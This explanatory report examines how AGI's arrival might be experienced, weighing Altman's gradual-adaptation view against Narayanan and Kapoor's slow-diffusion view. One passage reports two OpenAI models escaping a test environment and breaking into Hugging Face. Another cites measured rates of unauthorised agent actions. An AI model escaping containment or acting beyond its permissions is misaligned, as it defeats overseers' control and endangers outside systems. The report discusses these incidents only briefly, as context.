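# How people would first experience artificial general intelligence: scenarios for daily life, work and institutions

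## What would count as the arrival of general AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most of the mental work people do, at about human level. The word "general" distinguishes it from narrow AI, such as a program that can only play chess. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in a 1997 paper. Four years later Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with it independently and suggested it to Ben Goertzel as a book title, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Goertzel recalls in Musser's article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026) that people then considered anyone who talked about building thinking machines a nutcase.

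The term has since appeared in company charters, investment agreements and court filings, and it now has several meanings. These meanings refer to different events, which people would experience differently.

### Three definitions

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, turns this into a practical test of whether employers would rather hire the AI than a person for almost any job. By that test, employers and job applicants would be the first to encounter AGI. The first signs might be a vacancy that a firm never advertises, or a supplier's quote that no human team could match. AGI in this sense could also arrive rather late, after people had watched AI do many impressive things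 without replacing whole jobs.

People in the field tend to use a looser, informal definition: AI that can handle almost any thinking task a person can. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025), by Dragan, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes it as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". AI could reach this point on a day when no firm hires or fires anyone. Someone might type in a problem that used to take a specialist a week, get the right answer, and then get another right answer to an unrelated problem. This experience would be private, and people who bring hard problems to a computer would have it first, while a roofer might not have it for years.

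An older definition of AGI includes physical work. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early days, told Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that people there originally meant a system that could do any economically valuable task, including physical ones, at least as well as a person. He called leaving out physical work the "first concession" people make (*Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Under the older definition, AGI would have a body and could work on building sites and in care homes, so it is hard to see how anyone could miss its arrival.

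Leaving physical work out of the definition is a bigger concession than it sounds. Karpathy guesses that work someone could do from home makes up 10 to 20 per cent of the economy. Even if the true share is double that, a system that works only through a computer could take over all of it and still fall short of the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. So the charter, read literally, seems to require robots.

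Specialists disagree about whether a definition of general AI can fairly be limited to cognitive tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that such a definition isn't really general, because it leaves out physical abilities such as walking. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) exclude physical skill on purpose, because they want to measure only mental ability. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for a system that does almost all tasks, including manual ones, better and more cheaply than people.

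Definitions of AGI also differ in which humans they use for comparison. Legg distinguishes "minimal AGI", which can do the mental tasks most people typically can, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human thought, including developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. He expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Todd prefers to compare AI with skilled people, reasoning that employers don't choose workers at random. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) adds that companies disagree on whether AI must match people or outperform them.

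Small changes in wording can move the predicted arrival of general AI by decades. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but gave the same odds for the full automation of labour only by 2116. Both forecasts predate the advances of the past three years and deserve little weight now, but the 69-year gap shows how much the wording of the question matters. Aguilera Briones (2026) argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that more evidence about the machines will not settle this kind of disagreement, because the definitions measure different things. Whoever chooses the definition therefore also chooses when someone can announce that general AI has arrived, as OpenAI came close to doing in September 2026.

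Most people will not check AI against a definition. In *How to test for artificial general intelligence*, Ng (2026) thinks the public takes AGI to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. Ng may be right, but Todd reports that only about one person in ten knows what AGI stands for.

### Agents and uneven abilities

The word "autonomous" in OpenAI's definition points to agents, which are AI systems that take a goal from someone and carry out many steps towards it on a computer, such as opening files, sending messages, checking the result and trying again. Karpathy suggests picturing an employee or an intern. Users would go from asking questions to handing over errands. Todd thinks the human level is worth singling out because an AI with a narrower range than people remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that can do nearly everything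 they do is closer to an addition to the workforce.

AI does not reach human level in everything at once. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad mental abilities from a well-tested psychological theory of intelligence, gave each ten points, and scored two models. GPT-4, from 2023, got 27 out of 100, and GPT-5, from 2025, got 57, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Researchers often use the word "jaggedness" for this pattern of being far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem easier. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against relying on the total, since a system could score 90 and still have a form of amnesia.

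Todd's examples, from spring 2026, are more everyday. Models could then finish coding jobs of several hours, but he judged them worse than almost anyone at organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. Such examples go out of date within months, so the general pattern of uneven ability matters more than the specific tasks.

Because a model's abilities are uneven, two people can use the same one in the same week and form opposite, well-founded opinions of it. A programmer may find it as useful as a colleague, while someone renovating a bathroom may find it little practical help. The unevenness also means that there is no single day on which AI reaches "the" human level. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind therefore want a profile across ten mental faculties instead of one score. They expect that a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten would probably fail at some real-world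 tasks that most people can do.

### Capability, deployment, transformation

Even if everyone agreed on a definition, "arrival" could still mean several things. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, separate three stages. (Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.)

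- Capability: a system with the ability exists for the first time, most likely inside the company that built it. Outsiders may find this hard to verify.
- Deployment: the ability is part of widely used products or ways of working, but broad effects on society do not show yet.
- Transformation: AI begins to have measurable effects, on a large scale, on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states.

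A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different stages. Sarma and colleagues also point to 2024 policy exercises in which participants' recommendations varied widely depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

Nobody knows how long the gaps between the stages will be. Factories took decades to get much out of electricity, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and a capable enough system might help install itself. The company partly controls the gap before release. It may use a model internally for some time before releasing it, for legal or strategic reasons, which is called internal deployment. In a staged release, it gives the model first to selected users and later to everyone, often with limits. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*,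 defends what OpenAI calls "iterative deployment", arguing that society has to contend with each level of ability in turn and needs time to do so. After release, the technology spreads through firms, households and public bodies, a process called diffusion.

RAND's stages suit planners, but they largely miss ordinary experience. Deployment means wide use and transformation means effects large enough to measure, so a person whose job changes between the two fits neither stage.

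### One system, four dates

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory builds a system that can do almost any office task. After that, the only thing that changes is who has the system.

| Who | When AGI "arrives" | What they notice |
|---|---|---|
| An engineer at the laboratory | March, year 1 | She leaves it two weeks' work on a Friday and finds the work done, correctly, on Monday |
| An accountant who pays for early access | November, year 1 | It prepares a client's accounts and chases the missing receipts by email |
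| A claims clerk at an insurance company | June, year 3 | Her employer connects it to the claims database, and four claims in five stop reaching her desk |
| A retired bus driver who never uses it | Some time in year 6 | The council answers the phone at once, and his grandson has given up looking for office work |

The engineer dates the arrival of general AI to RAND's capability stage and experiences it through internal deployment. The accountant first encounters the system in a staged release, before use is wide enough to count as deployment in RAND's sense. The clerk encounters it through diffusion. The figure of four claims in five in her case follows what Karpathy expects for call centres, where AI would take about 80 per cent of the volume and people would handle the rest while supervising small teams of AIs. The bus driver's date comes nearest to transformation, though he could not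 name the day. All his evidence is second-hand, and he may well attribute the changes to a better-run council and a bad year for jobs.

The four people's answers to "when did AGI arrive?" span five years, although the system never changed, and none of them is wrong. The engineer has the best claim under the cognitive definition. Under the older definition, AGI has not arrived at all, since this system could never have driven the man's bus. The intervals are arbitrary, and real ones might be much shorter or longer. The order could also change. If the insurer had early access, the clerk might encounter the system before the accountant had heard of it.

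### Abrupt ability and abrupt experience

Much of the argument about AGI concerns takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person or large organisation of people. People disagree about how to measure its speed, and Sarma and colleagues set out two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes to days, moderate if it lasts months to years, and slow if it lasts decades to centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, which would still seem fast to people living through it.

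The forum post *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* collects definitions of AI takeoff because people who argued for "fast" or "slow" takeoff often meant different things. Another post, *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, argues that people often use "slow" to mean smooth, without jumps, and that a smooth takeoff could well be over sooner because AI would be speeding up AI development throughout.

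People's lives can change abruptly even if ability rises gradually. Suppose the insurer's system had improved by one percentage point a month, from handling 70 per cent of claims correctly to 95 per cent, instead of arriving finished. If the insurer would not use it below 95 per cent, the clerk would see no change for two years and then lose most of her work one Monday.

AI could also advance quickly while its effects spread slowly. A laboratory's model might improve greatly in a week, but a bus driver would still notice the effects gradually, as prices fell and the council bought the technology. Sarma and colleagues describe this combination of rapid takeoff and slow diffusion, and note that some people find it especially worrying because outsiders would see little of what a laboratory had until someone decided to release it. Fast-rising test scores are therefore a poor guide to when a clerk's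 job will change, and laboratories may be making progress even if her work stays the same for a year.

Five views of how AGI would arrive are common. One is that AI will improve in steps small enough for people to get used to each, so that no step feels like an arrival. Those who compare AI with electricity expect it to spread over decades, because firms and public bodies have to reorganise before they get much out of it. Others expect a sudden change at work when a "drop-in remote worker" becomes available, an AI that a firm can take on like a remote employee without rebuilding its systems. A fourth view is that laboratories will have AGI well before the public does, and will use it themselves while everyone else is still judging AI by older models. The fifth is that people will hand over one decision after another, each for a good reason, and realise only afterwards how little they still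 decide.

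## The view that it comes gradually and people get used to it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view. He expects AI to improve enormously within a few years, but in steps, with people getting used to each step before the next. They would notice many new products but hardly any turning points, and would mostly realise how much had changed by thinking back five years.

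Altman set out this view in two blog posts in 2025. In *Three Observations*, from February, he loosely defines AGI as a system that can tackle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields, and writes that "the world will not change all at once; it never does." He expects people to go on falling in love, fighting online and hiking in the short run. He compares AI to the transistor, which is now in almost every device people own but hardly anyone thinks about. He still expects the long-run effects to be huge, and asks readers to imagine an AI software engineer with a few years' experience that can do tasks lasting up to a couple of days with a lot of supervision, then a million of them, then the same in every other field of knowledge work.

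In the second post, *The Gentle Singularity*, from June, Altman writes that the takeoff has already started and is so far "much less weird than it seems like it should be". A "singularity" is a point at which technological progress becomes too fast for people to predict or control. He thinks the 2030s will probably be wildly different from any earlier time, but people will still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He says whole classes of jobs will disappear, but the world will get richer so quickly that it can consider policies it could never afford before. He thinks living through all this will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

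In 2024 Sam Altman predicted that in five years people would be saying the AGI moment "came and went", with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central. He repeated the forecast in October 2025, in a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, adding that the change would be more continuous than he and others had thought. By December he was using the past tense. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims 'AGI' might have already "whooshed by"* quotes his proposal that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by", in a "fuzzy period" when some people think it exists and others don't. This view is convenient for OpenAI, which would like to announce AGI, because the company could do so even if nobody had noticed it arrive. Altman suggested moving on to superintelligence, which he would recognise when a system could do a better job as US president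 or head of a major company than any person could, even a person with AI to help.

### Habituation and rising expectations

Altman usually cites the Turing test as a precedent. In the test, a person exchanges typed messages with a machine and tries to tell whether it is human. People long described it as the most important test of AI. Then computers passed the popular version and, as Altman told a16z, the world "freaked out" for a week or two and carried on.

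Part of the explanation is habituation, in which people stop noticing a change because they have grown used to it. Altman thinks most people have already got used to living with "incredible digital intelligence" after some initial shock. The rest of the explanation is that expectations rise. Someone who is amazed that AI can write a beautiful paragraph soon wonders when it will write a beautiful novel, and someone who has watched it make a small program wonders when it will create a whole company. An accountant who was delighted in spring that AI could read her receipts may be annoyed in autumn when it misfiles one. The software has improved since spring, but she now compares it with what she wants next and has forgotten what she had before.

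Falling prices probably help people get used to AI, since they pay little attention to things that cost almost nothing. In *Three Observations*, Altman says the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every twelve months. At that rate, a job that costs $100 today would cost $1 in two years.

This view has had one fair test. In June 2025 Altman predicted that 2026 would likely bring systems able to "figure out novel insights", and it did. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, lists among AI's recent results a proof that a version of the equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time, a proof of a well-known conjecture about quantum computers, and nearly a thousand security flaws found in Linux, with draft repairs. Most people outside mathematics and computing had no reason to notice anything different in the weeks when these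 appeared. Daily life went on, as Altman said it would, but this supports the view less than it seems to, because a proof about fluids does not affect most people's lives and so gave them nothing to get used to.

### Release in small steps as a policy

People get used to AI without anyone planning it, but a company has to decide to release its models in small steps. OpenAI committed early to this policy, called iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), it said that a gradual transition would let people, policymakers and institutions try the systems, adapt the economy and write rules.

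Altman told a16z that before ChatGPT came out, when OpenAI talked about AGI, people said it wasn't happening or that they didn't care. Once they could use a product, they cared a great deal. He defended the release of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, partly for the same reason. "You can't just drop the thing at the end," he said, arguing that the world would soon have to cope with video that could fake anyone, so it was better for people to see early where video was going.

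A more surprising supporter is Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence, a company that planned to build superintelligence without selling weaker products along the way. In November 2025, in Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that over the past year he had come to put more weight on releasing AI incrementally and in advance. He argued that people can't imagine powerful AI from a description, much as a young person can talk about being old and frail without any real sense of it. Reading an essay about what AI will do is interesting, he said, but seeing an AI do it is "incomparable". Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed the failures and corrected them.

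Releasing AI gradually is a good policy, but a company only partly controls the size of the steps. According to Fortune (2025), Altman said in July 2025 that the leading AI companies were in an intense race and that if OpenAI did not move quickly, someone else would. In a race, the time people get between steps depends largely on rivals' timetables and very little on how long people need to adjust.

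Early releases can also mislead people about later ones. Sutskever told Patel that AI doesn't feel powerful yet because of its mistakes, and that even most people who work on it cannot picture what it will become. Someone who has spent two years correcting a chatbot's errors may be poorly prepared for one that rarely makes them.

### Why no point on an exponential stands out

Altman makes a mathematical argument for this view, writing that exponential progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", although it is one smooth curve.

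A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every period. The formula is y(t) = y₀·gᵗ, where g is the yearly factor. The curve keeps getting steeper, but its relative slope (the rate of growth divided by the current size) is always ln g.

Genewein and colleagues give a realistic value for g. They estimate that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing power, companies spend 2.5 times as much on it, and better algorithms get three times as much out of it. Multiplied together, these come to about 11, which they round down to 10. If this year's total is 100, last year's was 10 and the year before's was 1, while next year's will be 1,000 and the year after's 10,000. On a chart tall enough to show the next two years, the past looks flat and the future looks very steep. A chart drawn a year later would have numbers ten times larger but the same shape, so to anyone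 waiting for the curve to "take off", that point would always seem to be just ahead.

The argument is sound for a true exponential, but Altman's own posts give reasons to doubt that the social and economic value of AI follows one. According to *Three Observations*, a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources that go into it, so if resources grow tenfold a year, intelligence rises by the same amount each year. But the post also says that theocial and economic value of intelligence rising at this steady rate is "super-exponential". Value would then grow by a larger factor each year than the year before, for example by doubling, then quadrupling, then growing eightfold.

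People experience what AI does for them and to them, which is much closer to the value it produces than to the resources put into it. So on Altman's own account, change should feel faster in the years ahead than in the years just past, even relative to where people are starting from. It would still come without a sudden jump, but people's success in coping with the last five years would tell them less about the next five than he implies.

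Hyperbolic growth, unlike exponential growth, becomes infinite at a specific date. Its percentage growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing, which could happen if better AI kept speeding up AI research. The simplest formula is dy/dt = k·y², and its solution is y = 1/(k(T − t)), where T is that date. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes twelve months, the next takes six and the one after that three, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues point out that in real systems, obstacles slow growth long before it becomes infinite, which bends the curve into an S. They also say that nobody knows at what point those obstacles would start to slow AI research.

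Change that is gradual across an industry can still be sudden for individual workers. If one insurance office in a hundred hands its claims work over to AI each month, the industry changes gradually over about eight years, but the clerks in each office lose their work in a single month.

### A series of changes instead of one

Genewein and colleagues also argue against seeing AGI as a single step. They define AGI as a system at about the level of a median person on most cognitive tasks, and they treat intelligence as a continuous scale on which the human level has no special place. Because an AI system's abilities are uneven, the first one that is at least average at nearly everything will already be superhuman at much of it when it appears.

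They also don't expect progress to stop at the human level. AI would stall exactly there only if several separate obstacles all proved insurmountable. They think it more likely, though with low confidence, that AI will either level off before AGI or pass fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence. Even if individual models stopped improving, companies could still run very large numbers of them together, much as people work together in firms and research fields.

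Falling costs are another reason to expect gradual change. If computing costs fall fourfold a year, which is a cautious estimate, a task that takes $1 billion of computing today would take about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. So for a decade people would keep encountering AI abilities that were new to them, even if the best models stopped improving.

The DeepMind group therefore concludes that the image of one transformative step "could be inaccurate", and that a series of transformative changes might be more apt, as AI brings breakthroughs in one field after another. This supports Altman only to the extent that it gives good reason to think no single day will deserve to be called the arrival. The changes may still not feel manageable, since each one is itself supposed to transform society. Within a few years, a family might go through a new treatment for a grandparent's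 illness, the collapse of a parent's profession and teachers who no longer know what to teach, and find three upheavals no easier than one. The report also largely leaves out social effects, and it does not rule out an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI so quickly that the passage to superintelligence is fast.

### Getting used to it or ignoring it

Patel and Sutskever opened their conversation by disagreeing about how long AI's progress will keep feeling normal. Patel said it was crazy how normal the slow takeoff felt, as he would have expected investment of one per cent of GDP in AI to feel like a bigger deal. Sutskever replied that people get used to things pretty fast, but also that the change was abstract, because people had so far experienced it only as news that some company had announced some dollar amount. Patel took this as support for a stronger claim, that things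 would go on feeling much the same to the average person even into the singularity. Sutskever disagreed, and said he had meant only the investment announcements. He expects strong economic forces to spread AI through the economy, and people to feel the effects very strongly.

Sutskever's argument is stronger. People had got used to hearing about AI, but that is poor evidence of how they will react to its effects, just as someone can read about a distant war every day and be no better prepared for one at home.

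Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that people have got used to even today's AI. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he asks who is included in Altman's claim that "most of us" are used to it. He thinks the claim might be true of Altman's readers but seems clearly false of the public, which opinion polls can help check. He isn't used to the latest models himself, although following them is his job. He says that because people are busy, they pick up a few easy uses, find ways to ignore the rest, and tell themselves they have adjusted.

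If people have adapted to what AI can do, they may adapt to the next step too, but if they have mostly ignored it, they have a growing number of changes still to face, and the calm will last only until someone starts using what AI can already do. Mowshowitz makes this point about harm as well as benefit. He thinks AI-driven scams, deepfakes and cybercrimes are so few because people do not yet know what is possible.

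Altman has said something similar. He told a16z that most of the world judges AI by ChatGPT, that programmers using OpenAI's coding tool think those people have no idea what is going on, and that a few scientists think the same about the programmers. He called the gap between what models can do and what people do with them immense. These remarks fit Mowshowitz's explanation of the calm better than Altman's own.

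Mowshowitz also objects that people cannot adapt to something that kills them, or compete for work against something far more capable than they are. Earlier technologies were tools, and people remained the most capable users of them. In chess, people working with computers could beat computers alone for a while, but eventually they no longer improved on the computers' play. He also notes that people had families and lakes in 1000 BCE, so a 2030s that still has them could differ from today in almost every other way.

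He also suspects a motive, reading the essay as an assurance that OpenAI has everything in hand, "so don't regulate me". He quotes Daniel Faggella, another commentator on AI, who does not blame Altman because the incentives make it hard to say anything else. A company that sells AI does gain from a calm public and relaxed legislators, but it also gains from excitement. Altman told a16z that OpenAI would not be building data centres so aggressively if today's model were all it would ever have, so its investors need to believe that something enormous is coming. *The Gentle Singularity* suits investors by saying that the takeoff has already begun, and reassures everyone else by saying that people will still swim in lakes. These incentives are a reason to give little weight to Altman's assurances as testimony, but they don't affect whether the argument about exponentials is sound.

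### Altman's change of tone in 2026

Altman had doubts about adaptation before 2026. In Stanford eCorner's *The Subtle Dangers of AGI* (2024), he worried that society might not adapt quickly enough to the long-term changes, a danger he thought people were more likely to overlook than a catastrophe. In December 2025, according to Fortune (2025), he told TV host Jimmy Fallon that the rate of change worried him and that one could imagine the industry failing to give people time to adapt.

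Altman gave these doubts more emphasis in 2026. In New Delhi that February, he said that the world was "not prepared" and that he now expected "a faster takeoff than I originally thought", which he found stressful, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*. He said this was partly because OpenAI's internal technology was speeding up the company's research. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* (2026) adds that he expected entire categories of jobs to disappear and called for an international body to monitor advanced AI, modelled on the one for atomic energy. In March, in remarks covered by Fortune (2026), he took up the idea that people had spent centuries learning to manage scarcity and now had to learn quickly to manage abundance. The year before, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he had written that people "are capable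 of adapting to almost anything".

In July Sam Altman said, "We are now, like, in the singularity," and sounded delighted. Days earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, reject his claim. They argue that a singularity requires machines that exceed human intelligence and repeatedly improve themselves, whereas a language model's internal settings are fixed once training ends, and the models that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. They are right about a single model, but they do not fully answer Altman, who was already describing in 2025 a "larval" kind of self-improvement in which people use today's AI to build the next one.

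A better objection is that Altman's version of the singularity is very hard to prove wrong. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) contrasts it with that of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who described an unmistakable break. In Altman's version, daily life still seems normal while the transformation begins, so anyone can count each new ability as another sign of it. If a quiet year and a dramatic one would both confirm the gentle singularity, neither is much evidence for it. Altman has used the word inconsistently. In October 2025 he had agreed with his host at a16z that AGI "won't actually be the singularity". He also said in late August 2026 that the industry, himself included, had been too ambitious about AI timelines, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*.

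AGI could still arrive gradually. Nothing Altman said in 2026 requires it to arrive on a single day, and a faster takeoff can be as smooth as a slow one. The claim that people will find the transition manageable is now much weaker, because it depended on their having time to get used to one step before the next, and a faster takeoff shortens that time. Some writers think people would be in trouble even with plenty of time, because they would gradually hand over their decisions without noticing.

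In 2026, Altman also drew a comparison with a pandemic, which poses a problem for his earlier argument. Covid-19 infections in many countries rose roughly exponentially in early 2020, with no special point on the curve, but most people who lived through it can still name the week their school or office closed.

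## The view that it spreads over decades, as earlier technologies did

A technology spreads only as people buy it, learn to use it and rearrange their work around it. Some researchers think this will slow AI's spread so much that its main effects will take decades, however quickly the models improve.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for this view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can keep control of, and that it will change society at about the pace of earlier tools. A normal technology can still be a major one, since they also call electricity and the internet normal. They think AI's effects will be slow because people and institutions change slowly, whereas Altman thinks the change will be fast and people will keep up with it.

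### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Moving a new ability from the laboratory into ordinary life is a long process. First someone has to invent it, for example by training a model that can read two contracts and find where they conflict. Then a company has to turn the model into a product that works with a law firm's own files and doesn't make up clauses. Many products fail at this stage. Basis Point Insight's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of the software company Epic's sepsis prediction tool, which performed poorly in real clinics.

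Next, users have to find out what the product is good for. In a September 2025 guide to their essay, published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of users used one on any given day. Finally, organisations have to change their job descriptions, contracts and insurance, and legislators may have to change the law. No user can make these changes alone, and they can take a very long time. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are plain.

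Speeding up one stage may therefore do little to shorten the whole process. Suppose, for simplicity, that the stages follow one another, and invention takes one year, building the product two, learning to use it four and reorganising fifteen. If AI research became so fast that invention took no time, the total would fall from 22 years to 21.

This is why Narayanan and Kapoor tell readers not to treat a disappointing new model as evidence for their view, or a breakthrough as evidence against it. When people asked them in 2025 what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be pretty much like 2025.

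### The precedent of electricity

The usual precedent is the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David studied. Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* gives David's main figures. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first central power stations opened, only 3 per cent of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories. Factories took roughly forty years to get half their mechanical power from electric motors, and the big acceleration in productivity came only in the 1920s.

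Factories were slow to benefit from electricity for a physical reason. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, which drove every machine by belts. Owners who replaced the engine with one big electric motor gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, which often required a new building. An insurer that gives every clerk a chatbot but keeps the same forms, approvals and departments is in roughly the same position as the owners who replaced only the engine.

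People can try a new AI model on the day it comes out, whereas they had to wait for wires to be laid before they could use electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this, but they distinguish access to a product from real use of it. They argue that most of the 100 million people who used ChatGPT in its first two months were trying it out of curiosity, and that two months is too short for anyone to have changed how they work.

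They also explain why adoption feels so fast. Someone who heard about the internet in the 1990s could wait years to decide whether to use it, because computers were expensive and there was little to see online. Now everyone can use a new AI product right away, so not using it is a choice, and other people keep telling them that they will fall behind. People would therefore feel hurried from the start, even if the real changes took decades.

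### Why demonstrations come years before dependable service

An agent that carries out a long task has to get nearly every step right. If each step succeeds with probability p, and a single failed step ruins the task, then a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a task of 20 steps, this gives:

| Reliability per step | Chance that the whole task succeeds | Failures in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
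| 90% | 12% | 878 |
| 99% | 82% | 182 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 20 |

A company that films ten attempts by the agent in the top row has a 73 per cent chance of getting at least one flawless run to show in a demonstration. The same agent would fail about seven in eight of the errands customers gave it. Even with the agent in the bottom row, a firm that runs 1,000 such errands a day would have 20 failures, and unless the agent flags them, someone may have to check all 1,000 to find them.

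Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, calls the progress from one row to the next a "march of nines". He told Patel that each extra nine takes about the same work, and that Tesla got through two or three in his five years there. At that rate, a system that is 90 per cent reliable would need roughly four more years to reach 99.9 per cent. Karpathy had a perfect ride in an early Waymo, Google's self-driving car, in about 2014, but in late 2025 he still did not consider self-driving finished.

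The consequences of a mistake matter as well as how often it happens. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a dialogue from April 2025, Narayanan says this is why he found AI more useful for writing research reports, where a reader can skip a bad paragraph, than for shopping, where a bad purchase costs money.

More recent evidence is mixed. In *New Paper* (February 2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan set out to measure reliability separately from ability, because the industry had no good way of doing so. According to Arachne Mag's summary of their results, *AI's Reliability Gap*, reliability is well behind accuracy and in some respects does not improve as models get better. GPT-5.5 committed fairly serious safety violations, such as unauthorised actions, on 6 per cent of tasks, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so on 12 per cent, though newer models have since replaced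 both. But in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (April 2026), Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues had an agent build an iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent made two errors in this long and messy job, and only one needed a person to step in.

The table's figures also apply only to an agent that never notices its own mistakes. If it caught and repaired nine out of ten, 90 per cent reliability per step would become 99 per cent, and its success rate on the whole task would rise from 12 to 82 per cent. Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, makes this argument to Narayanan. She thinks AI is still below human level at one or two key abilities, such as noticing errors and learning from few examples, and that once it has them, companies might not need to achieve each additional nine of reliability separately. Narayanan replies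 that closing the gap will probably take a long time, but he agrees that it doesn't have to.

### Karpathy's 2 per cent

Karpathy expects AGI to make no visible difference to economic growth. He told Patel that he had looked for computers and mobile phones in the GDP figures and couldn't find them. The first iPhone had no App Store, and its uses spread too gradually to visibly change the GDP curve, even though people remember it as a huge change. He thinks AI will also spread gradually, and that the economy will keep growing by about 2 per cent a year.

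At 2 per cent growth a year, output doubles about every 35 years. Patel thinks 20 per cent is possible, which would double it in less than four years. But the growth rate is an average, so it is a poor guide to what happens to any one person's job. A country can grow at a steady 2 per cent for a century while most of its farm workers, typists and telephone operators have to find other work.

For individual jobs, Karpathy describes an "autonomy slider" that moves as AI takes on more of the work. He would look first at call centres, because calls are short, similar and entirely digital. In his example, AI handles 80 per cent of the call volume. Karpathy, like Narayanan and Kapoor, expects people's jobs to shift towards supervising AI. If a company did replace its staff, he would wait a year or two before drawing conclusions, because he would expect it to rehire some of them.

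He also warns that people may still be doing work that customers can't see. A Waymo has no driver, but staff in remote centres help when the car gets into difficulty. Similarly, a caller might deal with an insurer that seems fully automated, while a clerk in another town approves every unusual claim.

Radiology is the standard example of why it is risky to predict the end of a job. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, predicted in 2016 that AI would soon make radiologists unnecessary. He based this on progress in recognising things in medical images, the most visible part of their work. Computers did become very good at this, but the number of radiologists is growing. Karpathy says the job turned out to be messy and complicated, and that it includes dealing with patients.

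Patel wonders whether partial automation might raise wages. If AI does 99 per cent of a job, the person who does the last 1 per cent limits how much gets done, so her pay could rise until AI can do that part too, and then collapse. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that pay would rise only if few people can do the last part. Radiologists, for example, train for years, so a shortage is possible. If almost anyone could do the remaining work, the people AI had displaced would compete for it and wages would fall.

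### What people would notice, year by year

In a world like this, a paralegal at a forty-person law firm might have the following career. The years are invented, but the order of events follows the four stages.

- Year 1: She can use a new model on the day it comes out. It shortens her emails and helps her son with chemistry. The firm bans staff from giving it client papers. She reads that her profession is finished, and nothing changes at work.
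- Year 3: The firm's software supplier adds AI to the document system. It drafts leases well, but about once a week it invents a clause. She checks every line, saves perhaps an hour a day and spends it on the backlog.
- Year 6: The firm's insurer agrees to cover AI-drafted leases if a named person signs each one. Standard leases now go through with a quick look, and the odd ones come to her. When two colleagues retire, the firm doesn't replace them.
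- Year 10: She spends most of the day supervising AI and calming down clients. The new trainees have never drafted a lease themselves, and they have trouble spotting a bad one.
- Year 15: The land registry starts accepting documents directly from approved AI systems, after years of consultation. Sales that took three months now take a week.
- Year 20: A trainee asks her when AI arrived in the law. She remembers the insurer's letter better than any of the models.

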